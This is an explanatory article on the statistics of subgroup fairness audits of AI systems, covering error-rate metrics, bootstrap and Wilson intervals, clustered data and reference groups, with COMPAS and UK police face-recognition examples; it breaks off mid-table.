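# Auditing subgroup performance gaps in deployed AI systems: bootstrap intervals, reference groups, and descriptive or confirmatory results

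## What a subgroup audit measures

A subgroup audit compares how often an AI system errs, or what it decides, for different demographic groups, such as women and men or people under and over 65. Auditors have used this comparison on hiring software, criminal risk scores, medical models, police face recognition and chatbots. Researchers also call it disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) describe it as conceptually simple, but point out that some design choices influence the results and so the conclusions a reader can draw.

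If a system errs on 12% of cases in one group and 9% in another, the gap is three percentage points. In an audit of 200 people per group, that means 24 errors against 18, a difference of six people, and a fresh sample of the same size could easily reverse it. With 2,000 people per group, the counts are 240 and 180, and a reversal is unlikely. Both audits report the same percentages, so a reader needs the group sizes to tell them apart. The percentages also don't show which errors the system made or whom those errors hurt.

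### Counts and denominators

Every audit starts from an audit trail, which records the system's outputs, the true outcomes where they are known, and each person's group membership. Auditors often have to assemble it themselves. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at the American news organisation assembled one for COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They then took later offences from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They used the sheriff's classification of race. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% contained an error.

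A subgroup is the set of people in the audit trail who share a demographic attribute. Members of an intersectional subgroup share two or more, such as Black women under 25, and the subgroup's rate can differ sharply from that of the larger group it belongs to. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the face-matching software that British police use to search the Police National Database. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The 5.5% figure combined a rate of 0.4% for Black men with a rate of 9.9% for Black women.

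Four metrics appear in nearly every audit, and an auditor can compute them from four counts per group. The counts below are ProPublica's. "Higher risk" means a medium or high COMPAS score, and "rearrested" means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
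| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Selection rate | 2,174 / 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 / 2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

The selection rate is the share of the whole group that receives the positive output. Here that output is a higher-risk score, which is unwelcome, but in hiring it would be an interview or a job. The false positive rate is the share of people with a higher-risk score among those who were not rearrested. The false negative rate is the share with a low score among those who were rearrested. Positive predictive value is the share who were rearrested among those with a higher-risk score.

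The overall error rate, which combines both kinds of error, is 36.2% for Black defendants and 33.0% for white defendants, a gap of about three points, similar to the one in the opening example. An audit that reported only this gap would miss much larger differences in the table. The false positive rate is 21 points higher for Black defendants, and the false negative rate is 20 points lower. A false positive can keep someone in jail before trial who would not have been arrested again, while a false negative can release someone who will be.

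Because each error rate has its own denominator, a subgroup's size is a poor guide to how precisely an audit can measure its error rates. Suppose a hospital's model screens 1,000 people from one group and 50 of them have the disease. The false negative rate is calculated only from those 50. If the model misses six, the rate is 12%, and one more missed patient would raise it by two percentage points. The other 950 people don't affect that rate, though they make the false positive rate fairly precise.

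Rare errors are hard to compare across groups even when the denominator is large. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which 401 recruits walked repeatedly past police cameras in London. At a face-match threshold that police have used in some deployments, and against a watchlist of 180,000 images, three recruits (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) set off a false alert, which is too few to compare ethnic groups.

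### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

An audit trail is usually a sample. Even a complete record of last year's decisions is a sample if the auditor wants to know how the system will perform on next year's applicants. Sampling error is the difference between the rate in the sample and the rate the auditor would find with unlimited cases of the same kind. Its typical size is the standard error. *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) explains this as how much an estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the audit on new samples.

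For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). In groups of 200 people, an error rate of 12% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and an error rate of 9% has a standard error of 2.0 points. To get the standard error of the gap between them, the auditor squares the two standard errors, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is 3.1 points, about as large as the 3-point gap itself. Because the formula takes the square root of n, halving the standard error requires four times as many people. The hospital's 12% false negative rate, measured on only 50 patients, has a standard error of 4.6 points.

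A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 200 people in each group, the interval for the three-point gap runs from −3 to 9 points, so the data are compatible with no gap, a small gap in the other direction, or a gap three times the observed size. With 2,000 in each group, it runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. Standard error formulas become unreliable when counts are small, and some metrics have no simple formula. This is one reason auditors use the bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and recomputes the metric each time.

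The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, assuming that the true gap is zero (the usual assumption) and that the rest of the statistical model holds. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In the example, the same three-point gap has a p-value of about 0.33 with 200 people per group and about 0.002 with 2,000, so the p-value does not measure the size of the gap.

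Even trained people often misread both numbers. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations. The most common misreading of a p-value of 0.33 is that there is a 33% probability that the groups do not differ, or that chance produced the gap. The p-value is calculated by assuming there is no difference, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. The American Statistical Association makes the same point in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), and adds that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for "no difference" either, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better.

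If auditors repeated an audit many times and its assumptions held, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals they built would contain the true gap. The usual mistake is to believe that the true gap has a 95% chance of lying inside the particular interval reported, when any single interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret these statistics. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made no meaningful difference. Intervals still seem safer than significance tests. In Australian studies that the review covers, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a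 test, against 13% when they saw an interval.

That last misreading can lead auditors to treat an inconclusive result from a small sample as evidence of fairness. In the police test, the software recognised Black men on the watchlist 94% of the time and white men 86% of the time, the highest and lowest rates of any group. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the National Physical Laboratory counted this towards its conclusion that the algorithm was equitable at that threshold. The laboratory explains significance as quantifying "whether the observed performance difference is likely due to chance", which is close to the reversed reading that Greenland and colleagues reject. The test included 51 Black men and 86 white men. A rough interval for the eight-point difference, counting each man once, is about −2 to 18 points. It would be fairer to call such a comparison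 unresolved, the term that *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends for subgroups where a gap cannot be certified from the sample.

No interval accounts for mistakes in the audit data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%; a simple correction lowered it to 36.2%. Such an error distorts positive predictive value, which is calculated across people with and without a new arrest. If the surplus reoffenders had the same distribution of scores as the other reoffenders, removing them would lower the positive predictive value for all defendants from 61% to about 52%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

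### Errors, outcomes and discrimination

A performance gap is a difference in errors between groups, and an auditor can measure it only where the true outcome is known. An outcome gap is a difference in the decisions that groups receive, so measuring it requires only the decisions and each person's group. In the COMPAS table, the 24-point difference in selection rates is an outcome gap, and the differences in false positives and false negatives are performance gaps.

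Auditors sometimes prefer the outcome gap because they distrust the ground-truth labels. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data access auditors need, measures selection rates in its recidivism case and disregards the recorded rearrests, citing historical racial bias in whom the police rearrest. It uses error rates in its public health case.

A performance gap can also arise from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, argued that the COMPAS error gaps follow directly from using a score that is free of predictive bias, in the sense psychologists apply to tests, on groups that reoffend at different rates. A later version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), gives the formula. With p as the share of a group that reoffends, PPV as positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR as the false positive and false negative rates:

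FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a score had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Equalising the false positive rates would require letting the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

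Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, extend the argument beyond criminal justice. Even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, so a gap alone does not show that a model is defective. Equal performance does not reliably indicate fairness either. A gap can still be harmful. Chouldechova went on to show that a score without predictive bias can put one group at a considerable disadvantage when a higher score brings a stricter penalty.

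Establishing discrimination takes more than measuring a gap. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns intent, from disparate impact, which concerns practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that plaintiffs in an impact case typically present statistics such as selection rates, and that the legal test also covers whether an equally effective practice would have done less harm. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes New York State's inquiry into the Apple Card, in which investigators used regression to analyze the lending policy and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

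The natural remedy is to compare similar cases across groups, but this is difficult. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of academic peer review, describes the problem. If papers with equal reviewer scores have unequal chances of acceptance, the editors may be holding one group to a higher bar, or they may have read something in the reviews that the scores leave out. A second test is to check how accepted papers fared later, because a higher bar for one group would make its borderline acceptances better. But the auditor observes the average of all accepted papers, not just the borderline ones, and averages can differ even when the bar is the same. The study therefore infers discrimination only when both tests point the same way, and treats disagreement as insufficient evidence.

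Wang warns that adding controls can shrink a real disparity if a control lies on the path from group membership to the outcome or is itself a biased measurement. A count of prior arrests could easily have both problems. ProPublica controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending and still found Black defendants 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

The absence of an overall gap also doesn't prove that there are no gaps within the process. At Barcelona's public employment agency, *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found that women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of the people employers hired, with no statistically significant disparity. But women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 times men's for full-time jobs.

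The 12% and 9% figures alone are therefore far from enough to decide what to do. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that most audits that take uncertainty seriously only report it, without a rule for when to fix the system, watch it, gather more data or leave it alone. Any such rule has to account for how wide the interval around the gap is, whether the 9% group was a sensible comparison or merely a convenient one, and whether the auditor examined two groups or forty before reporting this pair. If the auditor chose the groups, the metric and the test only after looking at the data, the result is descriptive rather than confirmatory and is weaker evidence.

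## Bootstrap confidence intervals for one subgroup

Before putting an interval around a gap, an auditor needs to know how precise each group's figure is. For the group with 24 errors in 200 cases, the standard error formula is enough. For metrics without such a formula, such as a median waiting time, auditors can use the bootstrap. Efron (1979) introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* and showed that it worked well on a variety of problems, including the median.

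### The algorithm

To get a 95% interval for one subgroup, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Compute the metric on the subgroup's n cases. Here n is 200 and the error rate is 12%.
2. Draw n cases at random from those same cases, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will turn up twice or more, and about 37% will not turn up at all.
3. Compute the metric on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep every result.
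5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

One resample might contain 21 errors (10.5%) and the next 29 (14.5%). Over many resamples, the middle 95% of error rates run from about 7.5% to 16.5%.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, considers 1,000 resamples adequate for a rough interval and recommends 10,000 or more where accuracy matters. *Confidence Interval Estimation*, a guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, suggests that around 100 can give reasonable estimates. That is few for a 95% interval, because each end depends on the two or three most extreme resamples and may shift if the auditor runs the program again. Extra resamples reduce this noise but add no information about the population. Hesterberg stresses that the bootstrap results centre on the sample's rate, however far that is from the true rate.

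### Why it works

The auditor wants to know how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true rate. With unlimited access to the population, they could find out by repeating the audit thousands of times. Efron's bootstrap instead treats the one available sample as the population and repeats the audit on resamples drawn from it. The sample's rate is known to be 12%, so the auditor can calculate how far each resample's rate falls from 12%. Those differences estimate how far the 12% is likely to be from the true rate.

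The bootstrap would be exactly right if the population had the same make-up as the sample. The two almost never match, but Efron pointed out that the sample lies at the centre of the populations likely to have produced it. Any good general-purpose method has to be nearly right at that centre, and the bootstrap is exactly right there.

His simplest example uses data consisting of zeros and ones, like a record of errors. The bootstrap variance is then p(1 − p)/n, the square of the usual standard error. So for a plain error rate, thousands of resamples only reproduce what the formula gives. The method also depends entirely on the sample resembling the population, and small samples often don't. Hesterberg says people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and that this is backwards.

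### Percentile, basic, studentized and BCa intervals

Step 5 gives the percentile interval, the simplest of several ways to turn resamples into an interval. For averages it is too narrow in small samples. Resamples vary slightly less than fresh samples would, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the interval makes no allowance for error in the standard error itself. By Hesterberg's figures, with 10 observations from a normal distribution these two faults reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 90%. (Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value.)

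The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, takes the argument about misses literally. If resamples tend to overshoot the sample's value, the sample has probably overshot the true value, so the interval should move down. With q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ as the percentiles of the resampled results, it runs from

2 × estimate − q₉₇.₅ to 2 × estimate − q₂.₅

The basic interval corrects simple bias, but on skewed data it reaches further in the wrong direction, away from the long tail. In one skewed dataset with a mean of 16.5, Hesterberg's percentile interval was 10.1 to 25.4, while the basic interval was 7.6 to 22.9. He advises against using the basic interval in practice.

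The trouble is that the size of a typical miss changes with the estimate. The studentized interval, or bootstrap t, deals with this by dividing each resample's miss by that resample's own standard error. If t₂.₅ and t₉₇.₅ are the percentiles of these ratios and SE is the standard error in the original sample, the interval runs from

estimate − t₉₇.₅ × SE to estimate − t₂.₅ × SE

Efron expected ratios of this kind to work better with the bootstrap than raw estimates, and in Hesterberg's simulations with normal and exponential data, this interval had the most accurate coverage overall. However, it needs a standard error for every resample. Where no formula exists, the auditor has to bootstrap each resample as well, so 1,000 resamples with 50 inner resamples each require 51,000 samples in total.

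The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, goes back to the resampled results and changes which percentiles the auditor reads. It uses two corrections. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate. The acceleration term a measures skewness, which the auditor estimates by leaving out one case at a time. The percentile to read at each end is

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

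where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. If both corrections are zero, this gives back the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For 24 errors in 200 it gives roughly the 3.5th and 98.3rd, and the interval moves up from 7.5%–16.5% to about 8%–17%. BCa does nothing about the narrowness of small samples.

With large samples and a roughly symmetric metric, all four intervals are nearly the same. When they differ noticeably, the data are usually skewed or the group is small.

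### The resampling unit

Step 2 assumes that each case is an independent draw. In Wang's example from chatbot audits, an auditor writes ten prompt templates and uses each one 100 times, with different names or places filled in. That makes 1,000 rows, but if the wording of one template causes errors, many of its 100 rows may be wrong together. The remedy is a cluster bootstrap, in which the auditor draws ten templates with replacement and takes all 100 rows of each template drawn. Wang advises reporting the number of templates as well as the number of rows.

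The cost of clustering depends on how alike the rows within a cluster are. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses a standard approximation from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of rows per cluster, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With B = 100 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The 1,000 rows then carry about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.3 times the one the simple formula gives. If ρ is 0.5, the rows carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

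The same problem arises when one person supplies several records, such as a patient with many scans. In the London police test, the bootstrap would need to resample recruits rather than individual walks past the cameras. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with 5 to 50 people contributing about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.1. A standard 95% interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

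A cluster bootstrap improves on this, but in the same simulation its coverage was below 90% whenever there were fewer than 20 clusters (here, people), so an interval based on ten templates is probably still too narrow. Anglin got better coverage with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person drawn. With 20 people, and after Anglin added a small correction for scarce data to both methods, coverage was 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap and 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. When each person supplied only about three texts, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary and the corrected cluster bootstrap was good enough.

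With a fixed budget, adding people narrows the interval more than adding records per person. At 90% accuracy and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates that 400 texts give an interval of ±4.3 points at ten per person and ±9.3 points at 50 per person.

Repeated records don't always require a cluster bootstrap. If the auditor draws rows at random from a large pool, few people contribute many rows, and Anglin found that ordinary intervals then kept their 95% coverage. The choice also depends on where the auditor wants the result to apply. If a company's product uses only those ten templates, they are the whole population, so it makes sense to keep all ten and resample only within them. If the result is meant to hold for prompts not yet written, the template is the unit to resample. Fairlearn's built-in bootstrap resamples rows, so an auditor with clustered data has to program the cluster version separately.

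### Metrics that need both classes

Some metrics are undefined in certain resamples. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is undefined when a resample has no positive cases. In a medical audit where three patients in a group of 40 have the disease, about 4% of the group's resamples will contain none of those three. With one such patient in a group of ten, the figure is 35%.

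*meval*, a toolbox for testing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses stratified resampling. It resamples positive and negative cases separately, so every resample keeps the original number of each. Fixing these numbers does little harm to intervals for AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, but it would understate the uncertainty in positive predictive value, which does.

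Fairlearn resamples the whole dataset, so the number of people in each group changes between resamples. In the guide's 18-row example, a group of seven has between five and nine members in the middle two-thirds of resamples. Hesterberg recommends that comparisons between groups keep each group at its observed size by resampling it separately.

Stratified resampling makes AUROC computable, but it can't add cases the group lacks. If a group has one positive case, every resample contains the same person. If the model ranks every positive above every negative, AUROC is 1 in every resample and the interval shrinks to a single point. Sutariya and Petersen therefore use Newcombe's formula for groups of 50 or fewer and for perfect rankings, instead of their usual AUROC formula, DeLong's method.

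### When errors are rare

Intervals for plain error rates collapse in the same way. Suppose a system makes no errors on 40 people from a small group. Every resample of those 40 also has no errors, so the percentile interval is [0%, 0%], which rules out any error rate above zero. But if the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 40 would still have no errors about 13% of the time.

The failure is less obvious with 2 errors in 50. About 13% of resamples contain neither error. That is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the percentile interval is 0%, which cannot be the true error rate because two errors were observed. The upper end, 10%, is too low.

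Formulas designed for rates do better. The Wilson interval considers every possible true rate and keeps those that the observed count does not contradict at the 5% level. It computes the standard error from the candidate rate, so it still works when the observed rate is zero. With 0 errors in 40, a candidate rate of 5% has a standard error of 3.4 points. The observed 0% is about one and a half standard errors away, and the candidate stays in. A candidate of 10% has a standard error of 4.7 points, which puts 0% more than two standard errors away, and the candidate drops out. For x errors in n cases, with z = 1.96, the limits are

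(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For 0 errors in 40 cases, the upper limit is 8.8%. The formula behaves almost as if the auditor had seen four more cases, two of them errors. The Agresti–Coull interval explicitly adds those four cases and then applies the ordinary formula.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate is before the audit, and updates it with the data. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, x errors in n cases give a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. A reader who accepts the prior can correctly say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. The table compares the methods on three groups.

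| Interval | 24 errors in 200 | 2 errors in 50 | 0 errors in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 7.5% to 16.5% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 7.5% to 16.5% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 0% |
| Basic bootstrap | 7.5% to 16.5% | −2% to 8% | 0% to 0% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 8.1% to 17.6% | 0.1% to no upper limit | undefined |
| BCa bootstrap | 8.0% to 17.0% | 0% to 10% or 14% | undefined |
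| Wilson | 8.2% to 17.2% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 8.2% to 17.2% | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

In the group of 200, the choice of bootstrap interval hardly matters. In the group of 50, the studentized interval has no upper limit because resamples without errors have a standard error of zero. The BCa limit in that group depends on how the software treats resamples with the same error rate as the original sample.

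Anglin measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. For a classifier with a true success rate of 95%, tested on 20 cases, the percentile bootstrap and the normal approximation each did so in only 66% of samples. With ten cases, the figure was about 40%. Perfect scores explain most of this shortfall. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gets all 20 cases right in 36% of samples, and each of those samples produces the interval [100%, 100%]. BCa was better but still unreliable below about 75 cases at that success rate. The Wilson interval's coverage never fell below 89%, and Agresti–Coull's never fell below 92.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is somewhat wider, but by design it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time.

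Invented cases can also be added to the sample before bootstrapping. Anglin adds one success and one failure, which brought coverage to 95% or higher at every sample size tested. For 0 errors in 40, this gives an interval of 0% to about 7%. With two of each, coverage fell as low as 25% in some small samples. The method is mainly useful for F1, a popular classifier metric that combines positive predictive value with the share of actual positives the classifier finds, because no ready formula gives an interval for it. In samples of 30 to 100 texts, 10% of them positive, the plain percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage for F1. Adding one invented case to each of the four cells (true and false positives, true and false negatives) raised coverage to about 95% in almost every setting.

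### A comparison on census data

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors should replace single fairness figures with statistical tests. The thesis reprints *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), whose appendix compares the bootstrap with two alternatives on American census data. A model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. For each subgroup, the researchers took the share predicted to earn that much and subtracted the corresponding share among everyone else. The intervals below are for this difference, in percentage points.

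| Subgroup | People | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

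The interval in the first row estimates the gap to within about a point, which is absurd for a group of two people. Its width implies that the model predicted a low income for both girls, so their rate is 0% in every resample and all the variation comes from the thousands of people in the comparison group. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap closely matches the normal approximation in small groups and does not correct its problems. The match is looser in the group of 12, but the bootstrap interval there is the narrowest of the three.

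Their alternative is a Dirichlet-multinomial model, which extends the flat-prior calculation from one rate to a comparison. It sorts everyone into four cells, according to whether they belong to the subgroup and whether the audited model predicted a high income. The prior adds one imaginary person to each cell. The method then draws many sets of four proportions that fit the combined counts, calculates the gap for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps. Ferrara and colleagues use this method when any cell holds fewer than 30 people and the normal approximation otherwise. As a check, they varied this threshold and counted how many violations the procedure flagged over 20 random splits of the data. The count fell from 1,159 with a threshold of one person to 1,097 with a threshold of 20, and barely changed at higher thresholds.

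That check shows that the decisions stabilize, but not that they are correct. The appendix compares interval widths for four subgroups but doesn't measure coverage. Anglin's simulation is stronger evidence against the bootstrap in small groups. The Bayesian interval for a tiny group also depends heavily on its prior. When the researchers replaced the flat prior with a weak one based on the training data, the upper limit for the two girls dropped from 48.8 points to 1.4.

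### The Learning Analytics study

Auditors of educational software often report gaps without confidence intervals. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (*Journal of Learning Analytics*), tested how far off such estimates can be by chance. They simulated classifiers that treated two groups identically, so any gap was sampling error. The smaller group had between 10 and 400 members in a dataset of 1,000, or between 10 and 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. They also varied the error rate and the share of positive cases, and ran each combination 100 times.

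When the smaller group had ten people, the error rate was 10%, and 30% of cases were positive, the middle 90% of the false positive gaps ran from −11.5 to 18.8 points. An auditor who saw only one of these gaps could have accused the classifier of bias against either group. The AUROC gap was even less stable. With ten people, 10% of them positive, and a true AUROC of 0.6 in both groups, it ranged from −0.56 to 0.40. The smaller group then has only one positive case, so its AUROC is the share of the nine negatives who score lower than that person. Raising the share of positives to 40% narrowed the range to between −0.23 and 0.29.

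The researchers then trained a model on real records of 3,630 students to predict who would graduate. It wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women who dropped out and 61.6% of the men who did. For this gap of 6.3 percentage points, they used another of Newcombe's formulas, which builds on Wilson intervals, and got an interval of −2.8 to 15.3 points. The interval is wide despite the large dataset because the false positive rate is calculated only from dropouts in the test set, about 210 of each sex. The AUROC was 0.032 higher for women, with a BCa interval of −0.004 to 0.069.

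The AUROC interval is probably too narrow. The researchers report resamples of 3,630 students, the size of the full dataset, but the test set contained only about 1,090. Hesterberg notes that an auditor can draw oversized resamples to see how precise a larger study would be, but should not report those intervals as real, because they overstate the data's precision. Resampling the test set at its own size would give an interval about 1.8 times as wide, or roughly −0.03 to 0.10.

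Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because minority groups in education data are often small, and readers easily mistake a non-significant result from a small group for evidence of fairness. An interval of −2.8 to 15.3 points makes that mistake harder because it shows that the model could be much worse for women. Readers can still make the mistake, however, and the researchers suggest that a wide interval that includes zero might be "cautiously" read as a sign of fairness. Such an interval is better read as inconclusive. Choi and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap to auditors who cannot enlarge a small group, which is poor advice for the very smallest groups, given Anglin's results.

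### Choosing an interval

For rates, the formulas work better than the bootstrap in small groups and equally well in large ones, so there is little reason to bootstrap a rate from independent cases. The table lists reasonable defaults for this and other situations.

| Metric | Data | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, selection rate or other rate | Independent cases, any group size | Wilson or Agresti–Coull; Clopper–Pearson for guaranteed coverage |
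| Any rate | Many records per person or template | Wilson or Agresti–Coull, with the number of cases reduced for clustering |
| F1 | Independent cases | Percentile bootstrap with one invented case per cell |
| F1 | About three records per person | The same, resampling people |
| F1 | Many records per person | The same, resampling people and then records |
| AUROC | More than 50 cases, imperfect ranking | DeLong's formula, or BCa with stratified resampling |
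| AUROC | 50 cases or fewer, or perfect ranking | Newcombe's formula for AUROC |
| Average of a skewed quantity, such as waiting time | Independent cases | Studentized bootstrap |

For clustered rates, Anglin divides the number of cases by the design effect, then reduces the result slightly to account for a small number of people. Each of these intervals describes only one group, so an auditor who wants 40 of them to all be correct needs wider ones. In a very small group, even a valid interval may be too wide to support any decision.

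## Choosing a reference group and estimating the gap

The difference between groups' error rates needs its own interval, because the intervals for the individual rates don't show how precisely the audit has measured the difference. Many audits never compute one. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness research on speech recognition and related systems, found that the most common practice is to list each group's performance without any measure of the gap.

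### An interval for the gap

Wang gives the example of a system that selects 12 of 40 people in group A (30%) and 80 of 200 in group B (40%). The gap is −10 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.40 × 0.60/200) = 0.080

The 95% interval is −10 ± 1.96 × 8.0, or about −26 to +6 points. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice as large as the one observed. In such a case, Wang advises collecting more evidence, avoiding confident claims in either direction, and considering whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

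About four-fifths of the squared standard error comes from group A. If the auditor found 2,000 people for group B instead of 200, the interval would narrow only to about −24 to +4 points. Finding more people from group A would narrow it much more.

When counts are small, Newcombe's interval, which Choi and colleagues used for their graduation model, is a better choice. For the lower end of A − B, the auditor measures the distance from A's rate down to its lower Wilson limit and from B's rate up to its upper one. The auditor then takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances and subtracts it from the gap. The upper end uses the opposite limits and adds the result to the gap. In Wang's example this gives −24 to +7 points. For a metric without an interval formula, the auditor can repeatedly resample each group separately, subtract one group's result from the other's, and use the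 percentiles of the resampled gaps as the interval.

All of these methods assume that the two groups contain different, unrelated cases. They don't suit matched cases, such as the same prompt sent twice with only the name changed.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

A common shortcut is to put an interval around each group's rate and check whether the two overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, note that data analysts often judge significance this way. But two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds

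1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

whereas the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds

1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the gap is always smaller than the sum of the two groups' standard errors, just as the longest side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. This is because the two groups' rates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. If the groups' standard errors are equal, a gap of 2.8 times that standard error is significant, but the groups' intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times.

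This happened in the test of the face-matching software for Britain's Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives false positive rates for searches in which the person pictured was not in the database. At a face-match threshold of 0.8, the rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.5 points. The separate intervals overlap (2.0% to 5.6% for women and 0.5% to 2.5% for men), but the interval for the gap, 0.3 to 4.3 points, excludes zero. The laboratory reports a p-value of 0.025.

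Checking for overlap is therefore too strict a test. In a typical simulation from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from identical populations overlapped 99.5% of the time, so this check would give a false positive in about 0.5% of comparisons instead of 5%. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching a 5% test. That level suits groups with similar standard errors; if one group's standard error is three times the other's, the right level is about 88%. Two 95% intervals that don't overlap do still indicate a significant difference.

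### Six possible references

The size of a gap also depends on what the auditor compares the group with. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the police software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects, 86.9% for Black subjects and 91.9% overall. The table compares the result for Black subjects with six references. The 90% standard is hypothetical, and the figure for everyone else is estimated from the group sizes.

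| Reference | Gap, in points | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group (white) | −4.4 | How does this group fare compared with the most common kind of case? | Failures that the largest group shares |
| Best-performing group (Asian) | −11.0 | How far is this group from the best result the system achieves? | The part luck played in the best result |
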